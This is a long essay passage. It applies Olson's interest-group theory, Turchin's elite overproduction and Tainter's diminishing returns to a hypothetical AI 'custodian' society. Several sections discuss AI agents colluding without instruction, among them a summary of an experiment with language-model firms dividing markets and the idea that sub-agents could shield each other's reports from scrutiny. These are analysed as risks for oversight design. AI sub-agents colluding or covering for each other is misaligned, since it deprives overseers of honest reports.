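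To test whether regulation causes slower growth, McLaughlin and Wong predicted each state's stock of regulation from its age, then checked whether the predicted amount was related to growth. A state with 10% more regulatory restrictions grew 0.37 percentage points less in a year, a large effect when average growth was 2.39%. But they had only 77 observations, from 48 states in 2021–2023, and age predicted regulation only weakly. The method also requires that a state's age affect its growth only through regulation, but old states differ from young ones in many other ways. The Mercatus Center, which published the paper, favours free markets.

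Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, statistically combined the published results and suggested that Olson's theory is too broad for econometric methods alone to test conclusively. Olson never gave up the idea that interest groups can make a democracy stagnate, but according to Rosser (2007), in *The Rise and Decline of Mancur Olson's View*, he somewhat changed his account of how this happens and how a country can recover.

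We therefore have good reason to believe that narrow interests organise more easily than broad ones and will accept large losses to others, but the evidence that long peace by itself makes a country increasingly sclerotic is weak.

### Permanent stability

A custodian would provide the long stability on which Olson's theory most depends. It would prevent the wars and perhaps the revolutions that he thought cleared interest groups away, just as it would remove the military pressure against favouritism. The governments under its protection would presumably still pass laws on tariffs and licences, and no defeat like those of 1945 would break up their lobbies.

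How much this matters depends on whether the burden keeps growing. Unger and van Waarden cite research which estimated that the number of American trade associations stops growing at about 1,400, when closures and mergers offset new foundings. If lobbying in general follows a similar pattern, a protected society would become sluggish and stay that way, but wouldn't get steadily worse. Peacetime policy can also reduce the burden. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, credits American antitrust policy with opening the computer industry to newcomers, through measures such as the break-up of the telephone company AT&T. This required a government willing to confront powerful firms.

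But a secure order also makes each privilege worth more. Suppose an industry can win a privilege worth $1 million a year, the campaign costs $1 million, and firms discount future income at 3% a year. If the firms expect an upheaval to end the privilege after five years, it is worth about $4.6 million, and only a firm with more than 22% of the gain would pay for the campaign alone. If they expect it to last forever, it is worth about $33 million, and a firm with just over 3% would pay. Groups too fragmented to organise in an unstable world could therefore organise under a custodian. Sunset clauses would reduce this effect by making privileges expire.

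The custodian might have the power to break up the lobbies itself. Unger and van Waarden observe that Olson's argument seems to imply that a country may need to restrict freedom of association to protect its economy. A custodian that acted on this would be deciding which citizens may organise, which goes far beyond preventing catastrophe. Economic stagnation is hardly a catastrophe in the relevant sense, so a custodian that keeps to its mandate will probably leave the lobbies in place and let the society stagnate.

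### Lobbying an allocator that takes no bribes

Some groups would want things directly from the custodian. A biotechnology company might ask for an exemption from the rules on dangerous pathogens, and two cities might both want the next defence system. The most valuable thing to win would be a favourable definition of risk. Suppose a large company makes expensive DNA synthesisers with built-in safety checks, and a newcomer sells cheap ones without them. If the custodian classified the cheap machines as a catastrophic risk, the large company would have a monopoly enforced by a power that no one could defeat.

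The custodian would not want campaign donations or a job after leaving office, so lobbyists could not influence it with the usual rewards. It would still need information, and the company in this example could mislead it with accurate studies alone, by funding research on the dangers of cheap machines and none on the dangers of its own. The small laboratories that would benefit from cheap machines are numerous and scattered, so they would probably submit nothing. A superintelligent custodian could correct for much of this, since it would know who had paid for each study and could run its own experiments.

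The custodian could not correct for the bias so easily when the question is what people want. Experiments on DNA synthesisers do not answer how many deaths a society should tolerate for cheaper medical research, which is partly a matter of values. If the custodian consults the public, organised groups will answer first and most often. It could survey a random sample instead, but the companies could try to persuade the public before the survey.

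The forum essay *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* describes this tactic in a society made up only of artificial minds. An agent that has got ahead can shape what the others perceive, so they never ask for a rule against it. The essay offers no model or data, and its author drafted it with an AI system, so it is an argument rather than evidence. Its point still applies to humans under a custodian, because a custodian that faithfully carried out the public's wishes would also carry out wishes that a lobby had instilled.

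Groups could also bypass the custodian and lobby the overseers to change the mandate. Overseers are human, so Olson's theory applies to them unchanged, and a custodian loyal to their office would enforce whatever definition they lawfully adopted.

Collective action problems would make such changes hard to notice, because checking whether the custodian still works for everyone is a public good. Suppose an independent audit costs $1 billion and would be worth $10 trillion to the ten billion people it protects. Each person gains $1,000, so nobody has reason to pay for it alone. A firm seeking an exemption worth $50 million, however, will spend $1 million to get it. Governments can pay for the audit out of taxes, as they do for defence, but interest groups lobby governments too.

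### When institutions no longer need people

This picture assumes that groups keep the power to press their claims, but they might lose it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that states and economies serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if nobody seized power and no AI rebelled.

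Broad groups would lose the most. A strike works by stopping production, and a strike by people who produce 1% of a country's output would stop almost nothing. The selective incentives that hold large groups together would disappear too, because a union can't make membership a condition of employment if there are no jobs, and can't picket without workplaces. Olson used the unemployed as his example of a group that shares an interest but can't organise, and under full automation nearly everyone would be in that position.

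Narrow groups might also lose their leverage if it rests on scarce skill. A 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics website, applies this idea to Germany's tax consultants, who profit from a complicated tax code and so have reason to oppose simpler rules. If AI can prepare tax returns cheaply, the consultants will earn less and have less to spend on lobbying. But the essay predicts that they will use their remaining influence to obtain a law that makes AI-prepared returns invalid without a certified professional's signature. An occupation that secured such a law just before the custodian took power could keep that protection long after anyone needed the signature.

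Owners of land, mines or data centres depend much less on anyone's labour, including their own. They are few, their stakes are large, and they would keep their income after workers had lost theirs. The loss of human leverage would therefore reduce the number of coalitions unevenly, leaving those of owners and of people with legal authority over the custodian.

Kulveit and colleagues were not describing an aligned custodian, and this affects how much the loss of leverage matters. A system that wants people to be safe does not need the threat of a strike to protect them, and it might even serve them better with fewer lobbies. Leverage matters if the custodian's goals drift or a few overseers capture it. People would then have no means of resistance, because the change that reduced sclerosis would also have removed the last check on the custodian.

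### Could the copies form coalitions?

In Olson's theory, society is partly protected from selfish groups because organising is difficult and most of them never form. This would offer little protection against copies of an AI. They can exchange messages almost instantly, and if they can inspect each other, none can pretend to want less than it does. As $C$ falls towards zero in Olson's inequality, so does the share of the gain that a member needs before it will act, so a million copies could organise nearly as easily as two.

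Martimort, in *When Olson Meets Dahl*, reaches a related result with a formal model of two interest groups that try to buy favours from a policymaker. The groups form efficiently when their members know each other's preferences. Free riding appears when members can hide their preferences, which humans can nearly always do but transparent copies could not.

Easy organisation is harmless among copies that share one impersonal goal, because they have nothing to organise for. The essay on a civilisation of geniuses claims to show that capture occurs even among minds without greed, but it also stipulates that every mind wants to keep existing and improving. That gives each mind a private stake, so the essay supports only the narrower conclusion that copies with separate interests would readily form coalitions, whether or not those interests are greedy.

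Olson expected encompassing organisations, such as large unions, to behave responsibly because their members bear much of the cost of their actions. A coalition of all the copies would include the whole custodian but would lack this incentive, because the costs would fall on the protected society, which is outside the coalition. Unless the copies care about human welfare directly, their $s$ is close to zero however many of them join.

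### Collusion in simulated markets

An experiment from 2026 shows how easily separate targets can produce collusion. It used a *Cournot market*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Olson used the same model in 1965 because a high price is a collective good for the firms in an industry. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. If each of two firms maximizes its own profit given the other's output, each produces 33.3 units and earns about 1,111. If both cut output to 25 units, the price rises and each earns 1,250. But a firm can earn about 1,406 by producing 37.5 units while its rival holds back, so an agreement to hold back needs trust or punishment to last.

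Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, put language models in charge of two competing firms that sold several products over many rounds. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in some products and leaving the others to its rival. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language models did this without being told to collude and without communicating directly.

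The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each, using three pairs of identical models and three pairs of different ones.

- With no rules against collusion, half of the runs ended in severe collusion.
- When the prompt contained a written ban, there was no reliable improvement.
- With a published list of violations and penalties, and separate software that examined the market results and applied the penalties, 5.6% of the runs ended in severe collusion.

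The enforcement software changed what collusion would cost the firms, without altering their decisions, and kept a permanent log of what it did.

The researchers were testing their own system, so an independent replication would be useful. In Olson's theory, collusion is also easiest between two firms, and each agent had a profit to pursue, which an aligned custodian's copies would not. We cannot tell from the pooled figures whether identical models collude more readily than different ones, which is the comparison that matters most for copies.

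The result is still relevant to a custodian whose sub-agents have local targets. If one sub-agent watches laboratories, another inspects weapons sites, and each receives computing power in proportion to its reported success, they could divide the territory and avoid questioning each other's reports without being told to. A sentence in the mandate against collusion might not stop them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in another kind of test had also coordinated without permission.

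Enforcement worked in the experiment because the enforcer had no share in the profits. In a custodian, the enforcer would probably be another sub-agent with a claim on the same computing power. The founders could fix its share in advance, so that it gained nothing by staying silent, and have it publish the evidence behind each penalty. Removing the competition for resources would protect the custodian better, because sub-agents with nothing to divide would have no reason to collude.

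## Turchin's theory of elite overproduction

Interest groups mostly fight over money, and a custodian could make everyone rich. After his model of frontier cohesion, Peter Turchin developed a theory about elite positions, which are harder to multiply than wealth. He argues that states become unstable when members of the elite and people trying to join it outnumber the positions available, a condition he calls *elite overproduction*.

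### How a society comes to have too many aspirants

The theory began with the political scientist Jack Goldstone, who compared revolutions to earthquakes in a 1991 book on the early modern world. Strain builds up slowly along a fault until a small slip releases it, and researchers can measure the strain even though nobody can predict the slip. Goldstone looked for similar strain in the general population, the elites and the state, and his approach became known as *structural-demographic theory*.

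In *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History* (2013), a draft of his book *Ages of Discord* (2016), Turchin described how the strain builds up in a modern economy.

1. The supply of workers grows faster than the demand for them, so wages fall behind output per person.
2. Employers gain what workers lose. Some commoners also get rich and try to turn their money into status, while established families get used to spending more.
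3. Aspirants now multiply faster than positions. The United States has one president, nine Supreme Court justices and a hundred senators, however many people want those jobs.
4. The losers must accept a lower status or challenge the winners, who often respond by closing ranks.
5. Some of the excluded become *counter-elites*, who recruit discontented ordinary people against the established elite.
6. Impoverished members of the elite press the government for jobs, which drains its finances.

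Turchin's main evidence that elites matter more than poverty is the aftermath of the Black Death. The plague of 1347–52 greatly reduced the population of western Europe, which left more land for each survivor. Disorder still lasted about a century, though it should have ended fairly soon if population pressure were its only cause. Turchin argues that it lasted because the surplus of nobles took several generations to disappear, as nobles died in civil wars, left few heirs or became commoners.

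### The Political Stress Index

Turchin measures the strain with the Political Stress Index, written Ψ, which multiplies three factors:

$$\Psi = \text{MMP} \times \text{EMP} \times \text{SFD}$$

*Mass mobilization potential* (MMP) measures how easily leaders could recruit ordinary people:

$$\text{MMP} = \frac{1}{w}\cdot\frac{N_{urb}}{N}\cdot A_{20\text{–}29}$$

Here $w$ is the worker's wage divided by GDP per person, $N_{urb}/N$ is the share of people who live in cities, and $A_{20\text{–}29}$ is the share aged 20 to 29. In *Social Pressures toward Instability*, Turchin (2013) explains that a surge of young workers lowers their wages and job prospects, and that people of this age are especially easy to radicalise.

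*Elite mobilization potential* (EMP) measures competition within the elite:

$$\text{EMP} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{E}{sN}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average elite income divided by GDP per person, $E$ is the number of elites, and $s$ is the number of government employees per head of population. Turchin assumes that elites divide whatever output workers don't receive. If $\lambda$ is the share of the population that works and $e = E/N$, then $\varepsilon = (1-\lambda w)/e$, so

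$$\text{EMP} = \frac{e^2}{s(1-\lambda w)}$$

If the number of elites doubles while total elite income and the number of posts stay the same, elite mobilization potential (EMP) quadruples, because average elite income halves and twice as many elites compete for each post.

*State fiscal distress* (SFD) is government debt $Y$ as a share of GDP $G$, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. If $T$ is the share who trust it,

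$$\text{SFD} = \frac{Y}{G}(1-T)$$

The table follows an invented country in which half the population works.

| | Before | 40 years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative wage $w$ | 1.0 | 0.8 | |
| Urban share | 80% | 80% | |
| Share aged 20–29 | 15% | 15% | |
| **MMP** | 0.12 | 0.15 | × 1.25 |
| Elites as a share of population $e$ | 2% | 4% | |
| Government employees per person $s$ | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
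| Relative elite income $\varepsilon$ | 25 | 15 | |
| **EMP** | 0.04 | 0.133 | × 3.3 |
| Debt as a share of GDP | 40% | 80% | |
| Share who distrust the government | 40% | 60% | |
| **SFD** | 0.16 | 0.48 | × 3 |
| **Ψ** | 0.0008 | 0.0096 | × 12.5 |

The fall in wages directly raises the index by only a quarter, but it also makes the elite grow. In Turchin's model, $e$ changes each year by $\mu_0(w_0-w)/w$, where $w_0$ is the wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it and $\mu_0$ sets the speed. With $w_0=1$ and $\mu_0=0.002$, a relative wage of 0.8 adds 0.05 percentage points to $e$ each year, so the elite doubles from 2% to 4% in 40 years. Cheap labour makes the elite richer at first, and competition within it becomes fierce only later, when too many people are sharing the gains.

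### The 2010 forecast

In February 2010, Turchin wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. Riots and demonstrations had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, but his calculated index for the United States was rising.

In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) checked the prediction against an archive of events drawn from newspapers. They counted anti-government demonstrations and riots of at least 100 people up to 2018. The yearly numbers rose about tenfold after 2010 in both the United States and Britain, and also rose sharply in France, Italy and Spain.

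Turchin got the direction right when many commentators expected the opposite, but this is a weak test of his explanation. He gave no numerical forecast that could have proved wrong, and protests were so rare by 2010 that a rise was more likely than a further fall. He had also found a separate pattern in American violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which would have led him to the same forecast because the next peak was due around 2020. The similar timing in five countries could reflect a shared shock, such as the 2008 financial crisis, and the index leaves out foreign influences. Peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as frequent as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the 1960s. Most of the growth was therefore in lawful protest, which is far from state collapse.

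Japan should provide a better test. Peter Turchin's *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*, a list of his research and press coverage, includes a 2025 study in which he and Georg Orlandi forecast instability there up to 2050 under several scenarios. They plan to check the forecasts' accuracy after ten years.

### Historical cases and critics

Researchers have also applied the theory to at least twenty past crises, including the English Civil War, the French Revolution, Russia's Time of Troubles and the American Civil War. Turchin and Korotayev concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had used the same data to build the theory, but argue that most later tests used new data. A bigger problem is that almost all of these cases are crises. To learn how often the index gives a false alarm, we would need as many societies that stayed calm under similar strain. Britain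 after 1832, one of the cases, comes close, since its Chartist movement for voting rights did not end in revolution.

The data are also thin. The index measures Americans' trust in their government with a survey that began in 1958, so researchers need substitutes for earlier periods. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress*, acknowledge that some parts of the index require modelling, extrapolation or an educated guess. The theory's founders, Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone, caution in *Linking “Micro” to “Macro” Models of State Breakdown* that in individual cases forecasters struggle to tell when a seemingly stable state has become fragile, whether protests will grow into revolution, and which groups will supply the radicals.

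The political scientist Yascha Mounk attacks the theory's central concept in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*. He quotes Fukuyama's complaint that Turchin's elite is sometimes the top 1% by income, sometimes the top 10% and sometimes any professional with a degree. Mounk therefore separates two claims. The broad one is that too many people expect a prosperous life and don't get it. He accepts that this has destabilised developing countries such as South Korea, whose law schools in 1960 produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. But he points out that in the United States, median household income is $117,600 for people with a bachelor's degree and $80,610 for all households.

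In the narrow version of the theory, too many people want the few positions that confer great prestige. Mounk agrees but thinks this has always been true. New history doctorates outnumbered academic jobs about as badly in the 1970s as they do now, and most failed academics find decent work elsewhere. He adds that the people behind recent American upheavals, such as Steve Bannon, have little in common with a jobless historian.

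This last objection doesn't damage Turchin's account much, because his counter-elites include people who have made money but find the political class closed to them. A rich outsider who runs against that class fits this description better than an unemployed historian does. Mounk's complaint about definitions is more serious. If researchers can choose among three definitions of the elite, at least one of the groups defined will probably have grown before any given crisis.

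### Feedback loops instead of a clock

Peter Turchin's *Does History Cycle?* rejects the view, often attributed to him, that history repeats on a schedule. It compares revolutions with the rise and fall of mouse populations. When mice are plentiful, weasels breed until they have eaten most of the mice, then starve, and the mice recover. You can predict the next crash by counting the weasels, but knowing how many years have passed since the last one doesn't help.

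The speed of the loop depends on the society. Turchin suggests that the dynasties Ibn Khaldun described fell within about a century because rich men had many wives and elite numbers grew quickly, whereas cycles in monogamous Christian Europe took two or three centuries. He also attributes the Mamluk regime's stability to its ban on inherited rank, which meant that the number of slaves bought each year set the size of the elite. He worries that the descendants of Saudi Arabia's founder will multiply until their allowances exceed the oil revenue left after the state has paid to keep ordinary people content.

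American violence does seem to follow a regular cycle of roughly 50 years, but Turchin treats this as a separate process, which he has not found in Chinese data. He also argued in *Human Unpredictability is Overrated* (2026) that nobody can forecast societies accurately far ahead, because small initial differences grow into large ones.

If Turchin is right, the fragility of a custodian's society would depend on measurable quantities, such as the number of aspirants per post, rather than simply on its age. The custodian could track these quantities far better than any historian.

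### AI and surplus graduates

In Turchin's usual sequence, the number of people seeking elite positions grows faster than the number of positions. AI could produce the same surplus by eliminating positions. In the formula for elite mobilization potential (EMP), halving the number of government jobs per person doubles EMP, even if the number of people seeking those jobs stays the same.

Small Wars Journal (2025) used Turchin's and Goldstone's work to warn that highly capable AI could destroy elite employment, with potentially catastrophic political effects. In their essay *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), Milanović and Nils Gilman similarly argue that AI threatens the meritocracy. Turchin's own recent comments concern graduates in general. In 2025 he attributed Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor of New York largely to young graduates who earn barely enough to live on. In October 2026 he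 told *Le Monde* that he opposed restricting access to university, and in an interview with the Niskanen Center he denied that mass higher education makes elite overproduction permanent.

The labour-market evidence is mixed.

- Lichtenberg (2026), in *42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don’t need*, a degree, took that figure from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and connected it with youth protests in several countries.
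- UnHerd's *The AI jobs-apocalypse is here* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 employers had cited AI as a factor in nearly 55,000 American layoffs. Salesforce shed 4,000 customer-support workers after AI took over about half of their workload.
- Mounk, writing about the class of 2024, put unemployment among recent American graduates at about 5%. He cited an analysis by the same Federal Reserve bank which found that graduates were no more likely to be in jobs below their qualifications than three decades earlier.
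- Dagnaud (2026), in *Jeunesse*, reports that nine in ten French graduates with a master's-level degree were in work six years after finishing their studies.

The 42% figure therefore looks less alarming, since a large share of young graduates has long worked in such jobs. The layoffs that American employers had linked to AI by the end of 2025 are also relatively few, about half the more than 108,000 job cuts of all kinds they announced in January 2026 alone. However, the French figure is from 2023, before most of AI's likely effect, and it covers people in any job, including jobs that do not need a degree. At most, the evidence suggests that starting a career has become harder, which falls well short of the collapse feared in Small Wars Journal.

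Whether such graduates are politically dangerous is a separate question. The Coddling Movie's *Degrees of Discontent* cites a finding by the Democratic Socialists of America, a left-wing organisation, that 80% of its members aged 25 or over had a bachelor's degree and 45% had household incomes below $60,000. Turchin would expect this, but some of these members may have chosen poorly paid work because of their politics. Mintz (2026) argues in *Elite Overproduction and the Future of the Humanities* that what happened to educated aspirants in the past depended less on their numbers than on whether institutions could absorb them.

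### Rank in a rich society

Getting richer would not by itself lower a protected society's political stress, because the wage $w$ and the elite income $\varepsilon$ are both measured relative to GDP per person. If the custodian made everyone ten times richer, neither would change. Lowering the stress would require sharing income more equally. Once AI did nearly all the work, wages could fall to zero while everyone lived well on public payments, so the index would have to use ordinary people's income instead of the wage.

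The custodian's inventions could also make it easy for governments to pay off their debts. State fiscal distress (SFD) would then be zero, and because the index multiplies its factors, it would be zero too, whatever was happening among the elites. But Turchin writes that he had no theoretical or empirical basis for weighting the factors, and multiplied them for simplicity. He and Korotayev also conclude from the historical cases that better living standards do not end instability until elite overproduction ends too. So a zero would result from his choice of formula and would not show that the society was stable.

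Early Rome suggests that people fight for rank even when they are not poor. The patricians closed their order to newcomers, and the plebeians who led the two-century struggle against them were wealthy and socially prominent. They wanted offices and the right to marry into patrician families. But Roman offices also brought control of the courts and influence over land and debt, so we can't tell how much the plebeians cared about rank for its own sake. Shutting out newcomers also does not always bring down a state. Venice closed its Great Council to new families in 1297, and the republic survived another five centuries.

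Abundance would probably produce more elite aspirants, because anyone could study for decades without needing a salary. It would also make failure less harmful, since rejected candidates would keep their homes and incomes. People could seek rank in thousands of separate fields, such as chess, surgery or local government, and societies could keep inventing new ones. I think this would satisfy most aspirants. But societies couldn't usefully multiply positions with power over everyone else, above all the seats on the custodian's board, because giving a thousand people such a seat would leave each with almost no power.

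### When nobody can win a revolt

In Turchin's theory, elite conflict becomes dangerous when counter-elites find followers and the state can't afford to stop them. A custodian would remove the second condition, because it needs no taxes to pay soldiers and its AI forces would not change sides. *How Do Societies End “End Times”?* (Turchin, 2025) compares a society heading for crisis to a ball rolling down a narrow valley that opens out at the end. The ball is very hard to stop, but some exits avoid revolution and civil war, and a custodian could block the others.

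However, civil war also reduced the surplus of elites. If a custodian prevented it, the surplus would be left to shrink through downward mobility and low birth rates, which might reduce it very little if rich people lived for centuries. The aspirants would keep their grievances while the custodian kept the peace. If the custodian stopped, for instance because its overseers suspended it during an upgrade, people could act on those grievances all at once.

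Ambitious people who can't overthrow an order have good reason to try to control it. The plebeians won their offices partly by refusing to fight for Rome, but a custodian would not need human soldiers, so its subjects could not pressure it that way. They could still campaign for seats on its board, accuse the sitting overseers of corruption, or promise voters a new mandate. A movement that persuaded seven of ten overseers to shut the custodian down would not need an army. Some of these campaigns might be justified, because a custodian whose goals had drifted should lose its authority. But counter-elites would have the same motive to attack a sound custodian.

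There is little scope for elite overproduction inside the custodian, because the system decides how many copies to run and a copy without a task can stop. The Mamluks similarly controlled the size of their elite by choosing how many slave soldiers to buy. Copies would compete for posts only if training had made them want posts.

### Longer lives

If the custodian's medicine let people live much longer, they could also hold their posts longer. Suppose ten billion people live for 80 years each, and 1% of them want one of a million prestigious posts, which people typically hold for 20 years. Each year 1.25 million aspirants are born and 50,000 posts fall vacant, so one aspirant in 25 eventually gets a post. If lives and tenures both became ten times longer, while annual births and the number of posts stayed the same, only 5,000 posts would fall vacant each year and an aspirant's chance would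 drop to one in 250.

The chance would recover if the population stopped growing. With 800-year lives, a stable population of ten billion has a tenth as many births each year as it would with 80-year lives, so the number of new aspirants falls as much as the number of vacancies and the chance returns to one in 25. The worst period would be the transition, while the old birth rate continued and the people in office stopped leaving. After that, the main change would be that disappointed aspirants could resent their exclusion for centuries.

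Longer lives would also reduce the supply of recruits for revolt. In the same stable population, the share of people aged 20 to 29 would fall from one in eight to one in eighty, which would cut MMP by 90% if nothing else changed. It is unknown whether people aged 300 would be any calmer.

Fixed terms would solve most of the problem. If every post still changed hands after 20 years and nobody held one twice, 40% of aspirants would eventually get one, compared with 4% today. But incumbents would have to accept the rule, and those with the most valuable posts would have the strongest reason to resist it.

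A government could instead absorb aspirants by creating more posts. Turchin counts this as one way surplus elites ruin a state, because the state has to pay their salaries. Under a custodian the money might never run out, but the new officials would want something to do, and each would have reason to require more permits or reports.

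## Tainter's diminishing returns on complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that the cost of extra officials, permits and reports can ruin a state, even when it has good reasons to create them. His theory doesn't depend on scheming families, lobbies or frustrated elites, so it applies to a machine more readily than the theories of Fukuyama, Olson and Turchin do.

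### How solving problems becomes expensive

Tainter uses *complexity* to mean the number of different parts a society has, such as offices, ranks and specialised trades, and how tightly it organises them. He builds his argument on four claims.

1. Societies are problem-solving organisations, which deal with famine, invasion and unrest.
2. They need energy to keep going. Before fossil fuels, most of it was human labour.
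3. A more complex society costs more per person.
4. Spending on complexity often reaches a point where each further unit brings a smaller benefit than the one before.

Returns on complexity diminish because people use the easiest solutions first. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, gives farming in northern Greece as an example. An extra hour of work there was about fifteen times more productive when farmers worked 200 hours per hectare a year than when they worked 2,000.

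Economists call the extra benefit from one more unit of spending the *marginal return*. If $B$ is the total benefit and $C$ the total cost,

$$\text{marginal return} = \frac{\Delta B}{\Delta C}$$

Tainter plots benefit against complexity as a curve that rises steeply, flattens, peaks and then falls. The table shows an invented kingdom at points along this curve. Each level of complexity uses another 10 units of grain a year, and the benefit is the grain that officials and soldiers save from raids and famine.

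| Level | Total cost | Total benefit | Marginal return | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 2.0 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 84 | 0.4 | 34 |
| 6 | 60 | 74 | −1.0 | 14 |
| 7 | 70 | 50 | −2.4 | −20 |

At level 7, the kingdom gets the same benefit as at level 2 but spends 50 more units. Falling back to level 2 would leave its people better off, which is why Tainter calls collapse "an economizing process". He defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of established complexity, within a few decades at most. Such a loss may be a relief for farmers even if it is a disaster for officials.

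A falling marginal return makes a society fragile in two ways. The society uses up its reserves on ordinary business, so it has nothing left for a major drought or invasion. People in its provinces also notice that they are paying more and getting less, and some provinces try to break away.

The kingdom in the table should stop at level 3 or 4. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* complains that Tainter does too little to explain why real states don't stop there. His answer is that new problems keep arriving. Suppose the kingdom is at level 4 when raiders get better weapons, and its benefit drops from 80 to 60. Spending another 10 units would restore the benefit to 80, a gain of 20, so the kingdom spends them and now pays 50 for what used to cost 40. After four such rounds, each of them sensible, it pays 80 for a benefit of 80 and gains nothing from having a state.

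The reviewer adds a second reason, which Tainter mentions only in passing. A farmer can abandon his hardest field, but a state struggles to abolish an office or cancel a benefit once people rely on it. Roman soldiers, for instance, came to regard the bounty from each new emperor as a right.

### Rome

Rome's conquests at first brought in more than they cost. In 167 BC, the Romans seized the Macedonian treasury and could stop taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquest of Syria raised it to 340 million. But Rome could plunder a province only once, and then had to garrison it for centuries. When Augustus ended the policy of expansion, the empire had to pay its soldiers out of each year's harvest.

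This was enough in ordinary years. In the 160s, however, a plague and a series of German wars struck together. Marcus Aurelius used up the 675 million denarii his predecessor had left, auctioned palace valuables, and reduced the silver in the coins. Nero had begun reducing the silver in AD 64, and later emperors found it hard to resist doing the same.

| | Augustus (27 BC–AD 14) | Domitian (81–96) | Septimius Severus (193–211) |
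|---|---|---|---|
| Legions | 25 | 30 | 33 |
| Legionary's yearly pay, in denarii | 225 | 300 | 400 |
| Silver in the denarius | about 98% | 91% | 58% |

A soldier's nominal pay rose by 78% between Augustus and Septimius Severus. The silver in that pay would have risen by only about 5% even if the coins had kept their weight, and they had become lighter. Debasement let emperors pay for present emergencies and leave the resulting inflation to their successors.

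Between 235 and 284, civil wars and invasions nearly destroyed the Roman Empire. By the 260s its main silver coin contained less than 5% silver. A measure of wheat cost half a denarius in the second century. Its official price was 100 denarii in 301, and in Egypt it sold for more than 10,000 in 338.

Diocletian and Constantine saved the empire by enlarging its government. The army grew from just over 300,000 men before the crisis to between 500,000 and 600,000, and the civil service may have doubled. To pay for this, the state took about a third of a peasant proprietor's crop. It taxed land whether or not anyone farmed it, and it could make neighbours pay the tax on abandoned fields. By the reign of Valens (364–378), farmers in some provinces had deserted between a third and a half of the arable land. This spending brought no new territory or wealth and only preserved the empire.

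Some Roman subjects eventually preferred the invaders. Balkan miners went over to the Visigoths in 378, and the last western emperor fell in 476. According to Tainter, the smaller Germanic kingdoms that replaced the empire resisted invaders better and at lower cost. North Africa became more prosperous under the Vandals but declined again when the eastern emperor Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes.

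The eastern half of the empire is a difficult case for Tainter's theory because it had the same top-heavy institutions but outlasted the West by centuries. Tainter attributes the difference to the West having about a third of the East's budget and a northern frontier more than twice as long. That is plausible, but it means that available resources mattered as much as the shape of the returns curve. Plague is another complication, since it would have raised the burden on each surviving taxpayer even if the government had become no less efficient.

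Tainter's best evidence comes from comparing similar shocks at different dates. The invasions that overwhelmed the West in the early fifth century were smaller than some that Rome had defeated in the late third, though historians can only roughly estimate the size of these invasions.

### Falling returns in research

Tainter finds the same pattern in modern medicine. He divided American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, and the result fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. The basic research behind penicillin had cost no more than $20,000, and the remaining diseases were harder to cure. This index exaggerates the decline because it doesn't count the benefits of treatments that relieve pain or restore movement without lengthening life.

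In a later study of research productivity, *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Tainter (2010) found that American patents per inventor fell by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005. Patents are a poor measure of knowledge, since one may cover a trivial improvement and another a new class of drug.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measured research productivity as growth per researcher instead of using patents, for the American economy as a whole and for particular fields. For the whole economy, growth per researcher halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double in that time to keep growth at the same rate. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

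This is strong evidence of diminishing returns, but not of approaching collapse. The United States grew much richer over the same decades. Marginal returns can fall for a very long time before they drop below marginal cost, and Tainter gives no way to tell how close an existing society is to that point.

### Doubts about the theory

No one has a unit for measuring complexity. Tainter concedes that he could not test his theory with numbers, because no ancient society that collapsed kept adequate records. Instead he examined whether his framework made sense of Rome, the Maya cities and the Chaco communities of the American Southwest. Because the framework covers taxes, irrigation, patents and monuments, anyone applying it will usually find something whose returns are falling. Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the 'Great Simplification'* (2026) reports that the anthropologist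 Edmund Leach criticised the theory for this kind of simplicity and universality soon after it appeared.

The theory also treats a society as a single problem solver with one set of benefits. Garden Earth's *Is an increasing complexity a result of inevitable processes* doubts that complexity comes mainly from solving real problems, and a reader's comment on the essay argues that elites build states to serve themselves. Tainter (2006) partly accepts this point, noting that in a hierarchy the benefits of complexity often go to the top while the costs fall on the bottom, where decision-makers don't see them. A state can then grow past its best size because the people choosing that size don't bear those costs.

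The largest gap in Tainter's theory concerns new energy. He says that a conquest, or a fuel such as coal, can raise the returns on complexity for a time. Europe kept up centuries of ruinous military competition by drawing first on its colonies and then on fossil fuels, which he attributes partly to luck. The theory therefore predicts collapse unless a society finds a new source of energy, and we learn only afterwards whether it did. Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, quotes Tainter's conclusion that abundant energy might not reverse the falling return on investment in complexity but would make it easier "to finance that investment". If so, a society's fate depends on whether its resources grow faster than its need for them.

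### A problem solver without a staff

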